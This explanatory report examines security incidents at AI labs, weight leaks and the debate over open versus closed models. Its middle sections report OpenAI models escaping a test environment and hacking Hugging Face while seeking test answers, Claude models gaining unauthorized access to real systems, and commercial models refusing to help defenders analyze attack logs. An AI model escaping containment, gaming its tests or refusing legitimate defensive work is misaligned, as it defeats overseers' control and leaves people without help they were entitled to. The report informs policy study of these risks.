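# Security Incidents at Closed-Weight AI Labs and the Claim That They Cause More Misuse Than Open-Weight Releases

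## What does it mean to say that closed AI labs, not open releases, are the main source of misuse?

Companies that build large AI models offer them in two main ways. Some keep the model on their own computers and let people use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Others publish the model itself, so anyone can download, run and change it. Governments, companies and researchers have argued for years over whether publishing is too dangerous. After a run of security failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers in the spring and summer of 2026, defenders of publishing had a new reply, that the trouble comes mainly from the labs that keep their models closed. That claim can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

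### Hosted services and downloads

A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private. When someone types a question into Claude, Anthropic's assistant, the text travels to a data center where the model runs, and only the answer comes back. This arrangement is called a hosted service.

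An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights. Meta released one called Muse Glimmer in August 2026. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that it can run on a personal computer. Anyone who has downloaded it can use it offline without Meta ever learning what they asked. Meta also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a stronger model it had at the time, "letting anyone download, inspect, and modify it" (Fortune, 2026). A developer can publish a model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release.

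Companies with similarly capable models can make different choices about whether to release the weights. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced comparable models in early 2025, OpenAI's closed and DeepSeek's open. Both are frontier labs if the term means companies that develop the most capable models of their time, but people often use it only for companies with closed models.

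Both open and closed developers try to stop their models from helping with crimes. They train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor for suspicious patterns, and set rules about who may hold an account. Most of these safeguards work only while the model runs on the developer's machines. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a closed developer keeps the ability to update filters, revoke access, watch how people use the model, and shut the whole system down.

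Anthropic used some of these powers in 2025, after a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to carry out break-ins. By its own account, quoted in iDrop News' *Nightmare Fuel*, the company spent ten days banning accounts, notifying victims and working with the authorities. Anthropic could take these steps because it had accounts to ban and knew whom to warn, although ten days is a long time for a victim.

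When someone finds a phrasing that gets around a hosted model's refusals, the operator can change its filter, and the change applies to every user's next request. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version, and people who prefer the old one will not switch. Users can also run the model with no filter, or retrain it until it stops refusing.

The bluntest power over a closed model is to withdraw it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Model Panic*, a think-tank essay from the R Street Institute that favors open models, both were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. One day after the order, the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released GLM 5.2 with open weights. Within weeks, hackers on Russian-language platforms were discussing how to remove its safety controls.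 Zhipu could train the next version more carefully, but nobody could recall the copies people had already downloaded.

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a large site for sharing open models, accepts this difference and bases a policy on it. The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face* describes a post in which he compares weights to steel and hosted interfaces to the firms that supply engines and parts. He wants regulators to hold the companies that host models accountable, because they have terms of service and can watch for abuse, and to leave alone the weights, which his own company distributes.

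The line between the two kinds of access is blurry. Zhang describes a spectrum that runs from models a company uses only internally, through hosted access, to full publication. Open-weight models also run on hosted services, where a cloud company can log what its customers do and ban those who misuse the model. A banned customer can then download the same model and run it privately, so the host has some control, but not much. Because hosted services offer both open and closed models, "misuse through a hosted service" and "misuse of a closed model" are different counts, and anyone who compares open with closed has to say which one they are using.

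### Five kinds of event

Journalists and lobbyists call very different events "AI security incidents". Five kinds come up in the debate over open and closed models.

- Theft of information or weights. Somebody copies a lab's source code, plans or customer data or, worst of all, the weights, which would let the thief run the model without the lab's controls. Accidental exposure belongs here too. Miller (2026), in *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, reports that Anthropic once exposed nearly 2,000 source-code files for about three hours.
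- Insider acts. An employee or contractor with legitimate access uses it against the lab's rules, for instance by copying files or lending out a password.
- Unauthorized access. Outsiders use a restricted model without getting hold of its weights.
- Containment failure. An AI system under test reaches computers or networks that its testers meant to keep it away from.
- Ordinary abuse. A paying customer with a valid account uses the service to do harm.

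One event can involve both unauthorized access and an insider's help. In April 2026, a small group in a private Discord channel began using Mythos, a model that Anthropic had shared only with selected companies because of its skill at finding software flaws. According to Miller, the group guessed the model's web address, and a contractor's employee helped with shared accounts and keys.

Ordinary abuse is misuse because a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, but it is not a security breach at the lab. Lawfare describes an intruder of questionable skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He often gave only vague instructions and left Claude to find exposed services, write the attack code and harvest the data. An attack like that requires no break-in at Anthropic or OpenAI, only an account and the right framing of the request. The model should have refused, and better server security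 would not have fixed that safeguard failure.

A containment failure is a security breach but not misuse, because misuse requires a person who means harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that the models were looking for the answers to tests that OpenAI's staff had set them. On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The labs' protections failed in these cases, and Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion, but nobody at OpenAI set out to attack it. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, also treats malicious use and malfunctions as separate categories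 of risk, and it counts loss of control over an AI system as a malfunction.

The newsletter Platformer complained that OpenAI "essentially left its models unattended for days on end", and carelessness on that scale deserves blame. But carelessness and malice need different remedies. A better test environment might have prevented the July break-in, but it would not stop a subscriber from using a model to commit fraud.

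Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, does not fit well under any of the five headings. A rival lab can use ordinary accounts to reproduce some of a model's ability without copying any weights. According to WIRED, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba in June 2026 of stealing its intellectual property this way. In a July 2026 letter supporting open weights, Microsoft (2026) and dozens of other companies warned policymakers not to confuse a common technique with misappropriation. Whether or not distillation violates intellectual property rights, it becomes misuse only when somebody does harm with the resulting model.

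### Three readings of the claim

The claim that closed labs are the main source of misuse could mean three things. The breach reading is that what thieves, insiders and intruders get out of closed labs causes most of the world's misuse. The tool reading is that most misuse is carried out with closed models, whether or not anybody broke in. The total-harm reading is broader than misuse in the strict sense, and holds that closed labs cause more AI harm of every kind, including accidents.

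The breach reading requires the most evidence because several things must all be true. Something useful has to get out of a lab, and the people who get it have to use it for harm. They must have been unable to do the same harm with an ordinary account or a free download, since otherwise the breach didn't cause it. The total misuse resulting from breaches also has to exceed all misuse by paying customers and all misuse of open-weight models combined. A reliable survey of misuse in which few cases traced back to a breach would refute this reading.

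In the Mythos case, the group got something useful but, by Miller's account, did not use the model for cyberattacks. Miller also quotes a security expert's inference that if a random Discord forum got in, "it's already been breached by China". This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because a state that had stolen a model or secretly gained access to one would keep quiet about it. So the absence of breaches from the known record counts heavily against the breach reading for fraud and extortion, because their victims complain, but much less for espionage.

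The requirement that the breach made a difference is hard to reconcile with one argument for open models. Researchers apply a similar test to open releases when they assess marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. The R Street essay uses this reasoning to defend openness. It reports that within weeks of the Mythos announcement, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results from older open-weight models, in part by running several of them together, so restricting Mythos did not keep the capability from the public. But if that is so, the people who got into Mythos gained little that they could not have got from open models. A defender of open models cannot easily argue both that openly releasing a capability adds no danger and that a leak of the same capability is a disaster.

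One could test the tool reading by sorting cases of misuse by the model involved and checking whether closed models account for more than half. A sound count with open-weight models in the lead would refute it, and open-weight models are certainly abused. The OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026) records a finding by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys that hackers exploit thousands of open-source models for scams, phishing, disinformation and child sexual abuse material. However, that figure is a number of models, and nobody can convert it into a number of crimes.

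A tally of published misuse cases will lean toward closed models even if the misuse itself does not, because the operator of a hosted service can keep logs and publish what it finds in them, while nobody logs a model on a criminal's own machine. Bengio and colleagues say that harms such as AI-assisted fraud and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

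Even an accurate count of misuse cases would not show whether keeping weights closed contributed to the misuse. The low-skill intruder described in Lawfare used two closed models, but according to the article he could now automate as much with an open-weight model that runs locally, such as Qwen 3.6. If most abusers are like him, closed models could be the usual tools of misuse because they are popular and convenient, and publishing more weights would not reduce the harm. The claim that abusers mostly use closed models supports open release only if they would do less damage with open ones. That is hard to believe, because open models lack the labs' monitoring and users can remove their refusals.

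The total-harm reading requires a common scale for adding up harms as different as a hacked company, a defrauded pensioner and perhaps a dangerous concentration of power. It also depends on closed weights having caused the accidents, and that part looks weak. The July escape happened while OpenAI was testing a powerful model before release, and a company that plans to publish its weights has every reason to run the same tests. Meta is an awkward example for this reading because its own model hacked another company only days before its chief executive published an essay praising open source, as Chan and Ortutay noted. Delangue, whose company was the victim of OpenAI's models, attributed the break-in to engineering mistakes.

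The causal part of the total-harm reading would be wrong if open-weight developers have as many accidents as closed labs when testing equally capable models. The reading as a whole would be wrong if people do more harm with downloaded models than the accidents cause. Only a handful of containment failures are public, too few to estimate an accident rate for either kind of developer.

### Who has said something close to it

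No published defense of the breach reading has turned up. Several prominent people have defended pieces of it, or something near the total-harm reading.

Part of this argument appeared before the incidents of 2026, in a July 2024 letter by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. The letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, explained why Meta gave away its Llama models. Some people had objected that China would get them. Zuckerberg replied that closing the models would not prevent this, because rival states are good at espionage, a model can fit on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are not run in a way that would make theft difficult. If he was right, a closed lab cannot keep its weights from a capable state, and closing them mainly deprives everyone else. His argument was about who can steal a model, and he did not say that stolen models cause most misuse, or any particular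 share of it.

Even then, much of his case rested on other grounds. Fortune (2025) quotes his wish that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies", and recalls that he said on a podcast the same year that it might not be safe to publish a model after a significant change in what AI could do. By August 2026, concentrated power had become his main worry. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, the essay that Chan and Ortutay reported on, he grants that releasing capable models carries risks but says the most dangerous scenario is "leading AI labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves". That is close to the total-harm reading, except that the harm lies in the future. He fears a single superintelligence, an AI beyond human capacity, that no other system can check. His argument does not rely on breaches. Miller attributes to Meta the blunter view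 that closed models create a false sense of security "while still leaking", but cites no statement by the company.

Most of the other statements that come close to this claim date from July 2026 and respond to the attack on Hugging Face. These writers cared as much about the aftermath as about the attack. Hugging Face's staff asked commercial US models to analyze the attack logs, but the models refused because the logs contained live attack code. The staff then analyzed the logs with GLM 5.2, which they ran on their own machines.

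Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) that users of a closed model "unintentionally launched a significant cyberattack", that other closed models failed the defenders, and that an open one helped them. In a post on X, Ng (2026) urged people to stop believing "the PR that closed models are safer". Lauren Goode wrote in WIRED that the hack "happened to show the opposite" of what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned about open weights. Delangue told Fortune (2026) that the leading proprietary models are dangerous to rely on during an attack.

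Ng's own word "unintentionally" shows the limit of this argument. The episode is good evidence that a closed lab can do harm by accident and that its safeguards can hinder defenders. But Amodei warned about people who download a model and tune it for malicious ends, and an accident at OpenAI is not evidence for or against that warning.

The London law firm Mishcon de Reya comes closest to a general argument for the breach reading. It says that "Safeguards applied at the vendor boundary constrain the compliant and inconvenience nobody else", and that restricting defenders' tools adds almost no safety when the threat is a state, an insider or a lab running tests with refusals switched off. The argument depends on that choice of threats. Few fraudsters will steal a model or test one with refusals off, and a refusal or a closed account may matter a good deal against them.

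Organized advocates have been more careful. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* announced an alliance, launched by the chipmaker in July 2026, which holds that the risks of misuse are "not unique to open systems" and "do not disappear in closed systems". This is a much weaker claim than saying that most misuse involves closed models. CompEdNet's *Tech giants link hands to praise open AI models* attributes to the alliance the statement that frontier labs "can't be trusted to properly secure sensitive systems", but the alliance's announcement contains no such statement. Both the alliance's members and their opponents have a financial interest in the debate. As Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out, Nvidia gains from every new model that needs chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money from models that only they can run.

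Other critics of closed labs worry about dependence. Marks (2026), a retired US general, argues in *there's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems* that the armed forces should not rely on a supplier that can change or withdraw a model overnight. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), published three months before the attack, criticizes closed software for leaving one vendor as "a single point of failure" when something needs fixing. Either criticism could be right whether or not closed labs cause more misuse than open releases.

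AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for open models but grants that, all else equal, an open model is "more susceptible to unauthorized misuse or modification" than its closed equivalent. For the tool reading to hold, this point would have to be wrong.

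## What has been stolen or leaked from AI labs, and did misuse follow?

Since 2022, hackers and employees have taken chip designs, source code and internal discussions from AI companies, and the companies have exposed more by accident. Three sets of model weights have also leaked. Very little known misuse followed. The claim that these incidents cause more misuse than open-weight releases depends on cases in which someone used stolen or leaked material from a closed lab to do harm they could not have done without it. Nobody has publicly documented such a case at a leading lab.

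### Break-ins and accidents

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The public learned of the breach in July 2024, when The New York Times reported it, citing two people familiar with the incident. The Star also published the article, as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

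OpenAI's executives told staff about the hack at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, according to Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*. They did not tell the public or the FBI. According to The Star, this was because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and because the executives believed the hacker was acting privately, not for a foreign government. That belief is less certain because they formed it without involving the police.

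Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed technical safety programs at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said it was for leaking other information and called the dismissal politically motivated. The company denied that his security concerns had led to it.

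No known harm resulted from the forum breach. Even if the hacker had taken more, it might not have mattered much at the time. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in mid-2024 that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society in someone else's hands. Her answer does not apply to later models, since by March 2026 Anthropic was saying that its Opus models could find previously unknown software flaws on their own.

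That month Anthropic had two accidents of its own. It left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft blog post about Mythos, the restricted model that outsiders would get into in April. A few days later, on March 31, it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), someone at the company had included an internal debugging file in a routine update, and the file pointed to an archive of the full code on Anthropic's cloud storage. Chaofan Shou spotted the file quickly, and within hours other people had copied the code across GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, so closing the original hole after about three hours did little to contain the leak.

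Anthropic called this "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". That description is fair because nobody broke in, but the code is just as public as if somebody had. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that an early version of Claude Code had also exposed its source in February 2025.

The leaked code was a harness, the software around a model that controls how it uses other programs and supplies some of its instructions and guardrails. It did not include Claude's weights, so someone with only the harness must still pay Anthropic for access or connect the harness to another company's model. Rivals gained more from the leak, because the code contained dozens of finished features that Anthropic had not yet launched, such as an assistant that keeps working while the user is away.

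This leak could plausibly lead to misuse. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that details of Anthropic's internal systems could help sophisticated attackers understand how the company deploys its models and work around its safeguards. Nobody has publicly traced an attack to the code, and doing so would be hard because an attacker who learned something from reading it would leave no sign of where the idea came from.

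OpenAI had a smaller accident three weeks later. On April 22, 2026, some subscribers to Codex, the company's programming service, saw names in the model menu that they were not supposed to see. The list included GPT-5.5, "oai-2.1", "arcanine" and several versions of "glacier-alpha", according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Patricia Miller, in her article on the Mythos break-in, reports that a few developers tried the unreleased GPT-5.5 before the menu disappeared, and describes the episode as an interface fault that exposed no weights or data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was already hinting at a launch that Thursday. Those developers therefore got the model perhaps a day early, on OpenAI's own computers and through accounts OpenAI could identify, and no reported harm followed.

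### Employees

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, committed the best-documented theft from an AI company. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During the same months, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, then began founding his own. He told potential investors that he could adapt Google's designs to build them a supercomputer for AI. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he resigned.

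The files described the hardware and software Google uses to train and run its models, including its custom AI chips, its GPU systems, a network card that moves data between machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The Justice Department's list of what he took does not include model weights.

A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. On August 20 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit China's government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria upheld the trade-secret counts and found the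 theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Each of the remaining counts carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Amy Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the US State Department has sanctioned his business network. There is no public sign that he built the supercomputer.

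For anyone citing the case as proof that China is stealing American AI, the August ruling is a better source than the January press release. The case does show that an engineer with ordinary access could keep copying files for almost a year. Google's designs leaked, but no known fraud, hack or other misuse of an AI model resulted.

The case against Xuechen Li is much less settled. Li was one of the first engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models. In August 2025 xAI sued him, alleging that he had taken trade secrets about Grok to bring to OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), the company alleged that Li quit three days after selling about $7 million of its stock, and that he later admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present. The suit against Li and an FBI investigation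 were still open in June 2026, according to heise's *AI secrets*.

xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to bring confidential material, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 and again on June 15, the second time without letting xAI amend it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarizes her reasoning: asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Even if everything xAI alleged about Li were true, the intended beneficiary would have been another closed lab, with safeguards of its own.

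In the most recent case, OpenAI staff found a recording device on September 30, 2026, in the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port about two days earlier. On October 9, FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives often used the room to discuss confidential research and product plans, and Alfozan had no authority to attend those meetings.

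After the discovery, OpenAI put a camera in the room. According to the FBI, the camera filmed Alfozan entering and checking behind the television. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff also opened an unattended bag and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder. OpenAI fired him and told reporters it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

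Alfozan is charged with trying to intercept conversations, a narrower accusation than officials' statements about stolen superintelligence technology suggest. His lawyer wrote in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for the Saudi government. Prosecutors replied that it was wrong to presume their investigation was complete. On November 24 a judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, over the government's objection, according to a CNBC story summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). His trial is scheduled to begin on January 20, 2027, according to *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026). Whether he planted the device, and if so for whom, is still an open question.

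### Why a chip design is little use to a criminal

Most of this material is valuable to a company that builds AI but nearly worthless to a person who wants to misuse it. To build a working model from Ding's files, which describe Google's chips, a company would have to adapt the design, pay a factory to make the chips, and connect thousands of them in a data center with enough power to run them. It would then have to write or adapt the software, collect training data and train a model, which can take months. Stolen documents save a competitor some of the design work and help it avoid dead ends, but it still needs a great deal of money and many skilled people, which is why Ding was talking to investors.

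A fraudster can skip all of this by opening an account with a hosted service or downloading a free model, and the blueprint for a supercomputer would not help them write a convincing phishing email.

Training methods are easier to use than chip designs, but only for those already equipped to train large models. If an employee leaks a better method for teaching a model to reason, a rival with its own data center can try it the next week and may get a stronger model from the same hardware.

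Know-how of this kind is also hard to protect. RAND, the American research institute, makes this point in a report on securing what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind progress in AI. A company can keep its weights in a few well-guarded places, but its insights are spread through code, documents, messages and people's heads. A forum post or an overheard meeting can give away an important idea, so a hidden microphone would be useful to a spy even though it can't record a model's weights.

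Weights are different because the expensive training is already done. A thief can rent the hardware needed to run a very large model.

Stolen designs could still lead to misuse indirectly. A rival might use them to build a better model and publish it with weak safeguards, and criminals might then use that model. The rival's decision to publish would matter at least as much as the theft, and no one could say how much of the model's ability came from the stolen designs. Rivals can also learn from a competitor's model through distillation, without stealing any documents. A government might have good reason to worry about all of this, since a foreign power with better supercomputers is a strategic problem. But that concern is about who leads in AI, and it is little evidence of who is using AI to commit fraud.

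A lab's records of customers' private conversations, its passwords, and the details of filters that attackers want to evade would be directly useful to criminals. OpenAI and Anthropic both said that their incidents had exposed no customer data, and Anthropic said that its incident had exposed none of its credentials either. There is no independent check on those statements, though customers would have had good reason to complain if their data had turned up for sale.

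### Three sets of weights that did get out

People have leaked the weights of proprietary or restricted models at least three times. These cases are the best available evidence of what happens after a leak, although none of the models was among the most capable of its day.

The first belonged to NovelAI, a small company that sells story-writing and image-making tools. In early October 2022, days after launching an anime-style image generator, the company announced that someone had broken into its GitHub code repositories. The stolen files, including the image model's weights, soon circulated as a torrent, which users download from one another's computers. The intruder's identity never became public.

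Hobbyists had NovelAI's leaked model running on their home computers almost immediately. They blended its weights with those of other image models, and popular anime generators of the following months, notably Anything V3, were widely believed to descend from the leak. Much of what people did with the model was what NovelAI's subscribers were already doing, but for free. NovelAI's service allowed sexual images, so the leak did not remove a strict filter.

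NovelAI had built its model by further training Stable Diffusion, an image model that Stability AI had published for anyone to download in August 2022. People who wanted to make abusive images without supervision therefore already had a free tool before the break-in. The leak added a model that was better at drawing anime characters. Offenders have since used models of the Stable Diffusion family to make images of child sexual abuse. The leaked model may have contributed, but nobody has published a count that separates images made with it from those made with the many openly released models in that family.

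The second and best-known leak was of LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights. Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, and offered it to researchers who applied, under a license that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the files. Somebody then proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page to save the company bandwidth. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted copies, but the files kept spreading. The person who leaked them has never been publicly identified.

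LLaMA mattered more than NovelAI's model because it was better than the models people could already download. Meta's researchers had reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most of their tests. On March 10 a Bulgarian programmer, Georgi Gerganov, published a free program that ran LLaMA on a laptop. Days later, researchers at Stanford University turned the smallest version into a passable assistant for less than $600 by training it on answers from an OpenAI model. The Stanford group worked within Meta's license, but many hobbyists copied the method with the torrented model.

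In June 2023 The Washington Post reported that an anonymous developer had used LLaMA to build a sexually explicit chatbot that played an 18-year-old woman called Allie. The same month, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that LLaMA's leak could lead to spam, fraud, malware, harassment and privacy violations. However, no large fraud or cyberattack from that period has been convincingly tied to the leaked files. The seller of WormGPT, the most notorious criminal chatbot of that summer, said he had based it on GPT-J, a weaker model that volunteers had openly published in 2021.

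People may have done harm with the leaked LLaMA without anyone finding out, since nobody logs what a scammer runs at home. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a better model that anyone could download and most companies could use commercially. After that, any harm from the leak became impossible to separate from the effects of open release. The leak gave people unrestricted use of a good language model about four and a half months before Meta released one itself.

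The third leak came from a customer of Mistral, a French AI company. In late January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a language model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, and users noticed that its output was suspiciously similar to that of Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that the model was Mistral's and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a company with early access. The file was a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model, which Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. Mensch did not insist on its removal, but suggested that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral.

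Enthusiasts retrained the model and merged it with others, mostly for storytelling and role play. There is no known case of serious misuse. Mistral had given away its first model through a torrent link four months earlier, which may help explain its relaxed attitude.

These leaks only weakly support the breach reading. An outsider broke in only at NovelAI. Meta and Mistral had given copies to people they trusted, and in each case one of those people apparently passed them on. Two of the three models were adaptations of weights that anyone could already download, so the leaks made less newly available than the word "stolen" suggests. They do show that giving copies to many approved users can quickly lead to open release, which took about a week in Meta's case.

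The best models of late 2026 can find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves, which the models of 2022 to 2024 could not do. The aftermath of an anime generator's leak is therefore a poor guide to what would follow a leak of one of these newer models, and it does not show that weight leaks are harmless.

### No confirmed theft of a leading model

As of December 5, 2026, no company, court or government has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights, including those of OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. No copy of a recent version of these models has appeared on the internet. The known cases at those companies involve conversations, source code, hardware designs and, at OpenAI, an alleged attempt to record meetings.

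How much the lack of known cases tells us depends on what a thief would do with the weights. A thief who published them would be found out almost at once. Strangers were running NovelAI's model and LLaMA within days of the leaks, and users suspected where Mistral's model came from about as quickly. A gang that rented out a stolen copy of Claude would need to advertise, and researchers who watch criminal forums would probably hear of it. We can be fairly confident that no one has done either with a leading model.

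If a government stole weights for its own use, the theft might never become public. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the lab might never notice. If it did notice, it might say nothing. OpenAI kept the 2023 forum breach from the public for more than a year, until two people told a newspaper. A lab that lost its weights would have more to hide from customers and investors, and the authorities might also prefer silence. The judge in Ding's case described him as no master spy, yet nearly two years passed between when he first copied files and his indictment.

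Evidence also suggests that a capable state could succeed. Security reviews reported by the Financial Times on December 4 found that OpenAI and Anthropic can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an overview of security at the leading labs, reaches a similar conclusion. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that rival states will get closed models anyway therefore remains a reasonable suspicion, but there is no confirmed example.

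A secret theft could have led to secret misuse. For instance, an intelligence service could be using a stolen model to break into foreign networks, and victims might discover the intrusion without learning which model was used. So nobody can rule out harm from stolen weights, although, as with the Mythos break-in, the doubt is much more about espionage than about fraud or extortion.

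## How well are the weights guarded, and would a theft equal an open release?

A government that stole a leading lab's weights could keep the theft secret for years, so the breach reading depends partly on how hard the weights are to steal. A spy agency that keeps a stolen model to itself is one user, whereas anyone can use a published model. This weakens the argument, made by some defenders of open models, that a developer might as well publish a closed model if a determined state will get it anyway.

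### Five levels of protection

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorts attackers into five groups, from hobbyists to the most capable governments, and defines a security level for each. A lab at a given level should stop most attempts by that level's attackers. Each level includes every measure from the levels below it. More than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government advised on the defenses.

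| Level | Attackers a lab should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, approval by more than one person, a program to detect disloyal insiders |
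| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of the weights even while the model runs |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from all outside networks, supervision of everyone with access |

RAND lists 38 ways to get at the weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery, eavesdropping and armed break-ins. Good protection against one may do nothing against another. A lab with excellent passwords can still have its weights stolen if somebody leaves a second copy on a poorly guarded machine.

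The weights of leading models are harder to steal unnoticed because they take up terabytes. Copying two terabytes takes about four and a half hours over a connection that carries one gigabit a second. If the hardware around the weights limits outgoing data to ten megabits a second, the same copy takes more than 18 days, which gives the lab much longer to catch it. Some of the experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly hamper legitimate use.

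A lab facing the strongest attackers has to assume some of its defenses will fail. State hackers hold stocks of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. RAND therefore asks for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. If each layer had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, two would fail together once in a hundred attempts and four once in ten thousand. Real layers are seldom that independent, because one bribed administrator may have access to several.

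The experts agreed less about the higher levels. Some told RAND that level 3 would be enough against anybody, while others said that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach level 5. A first version of a detailed standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in May 2026.

### Where the labs stand

The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026 that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. According to Faisal, the newspaper got the rating from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

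Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a good reason to distrust a precise rating, because an outsider cannot easily see how many employees can reach the weights or whether their software would let them copy a file. The rating also describes companies rather than individual models, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out, so it does not show whether the newest models are better protected than older ones.

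The objection does little to help Anthropic on state attackers, because the company had already conceded that point. In a risk report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. It described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together novel zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. According to Faisal, it added that no frontier developer meets that bar and that it is investing heavily to meet it.

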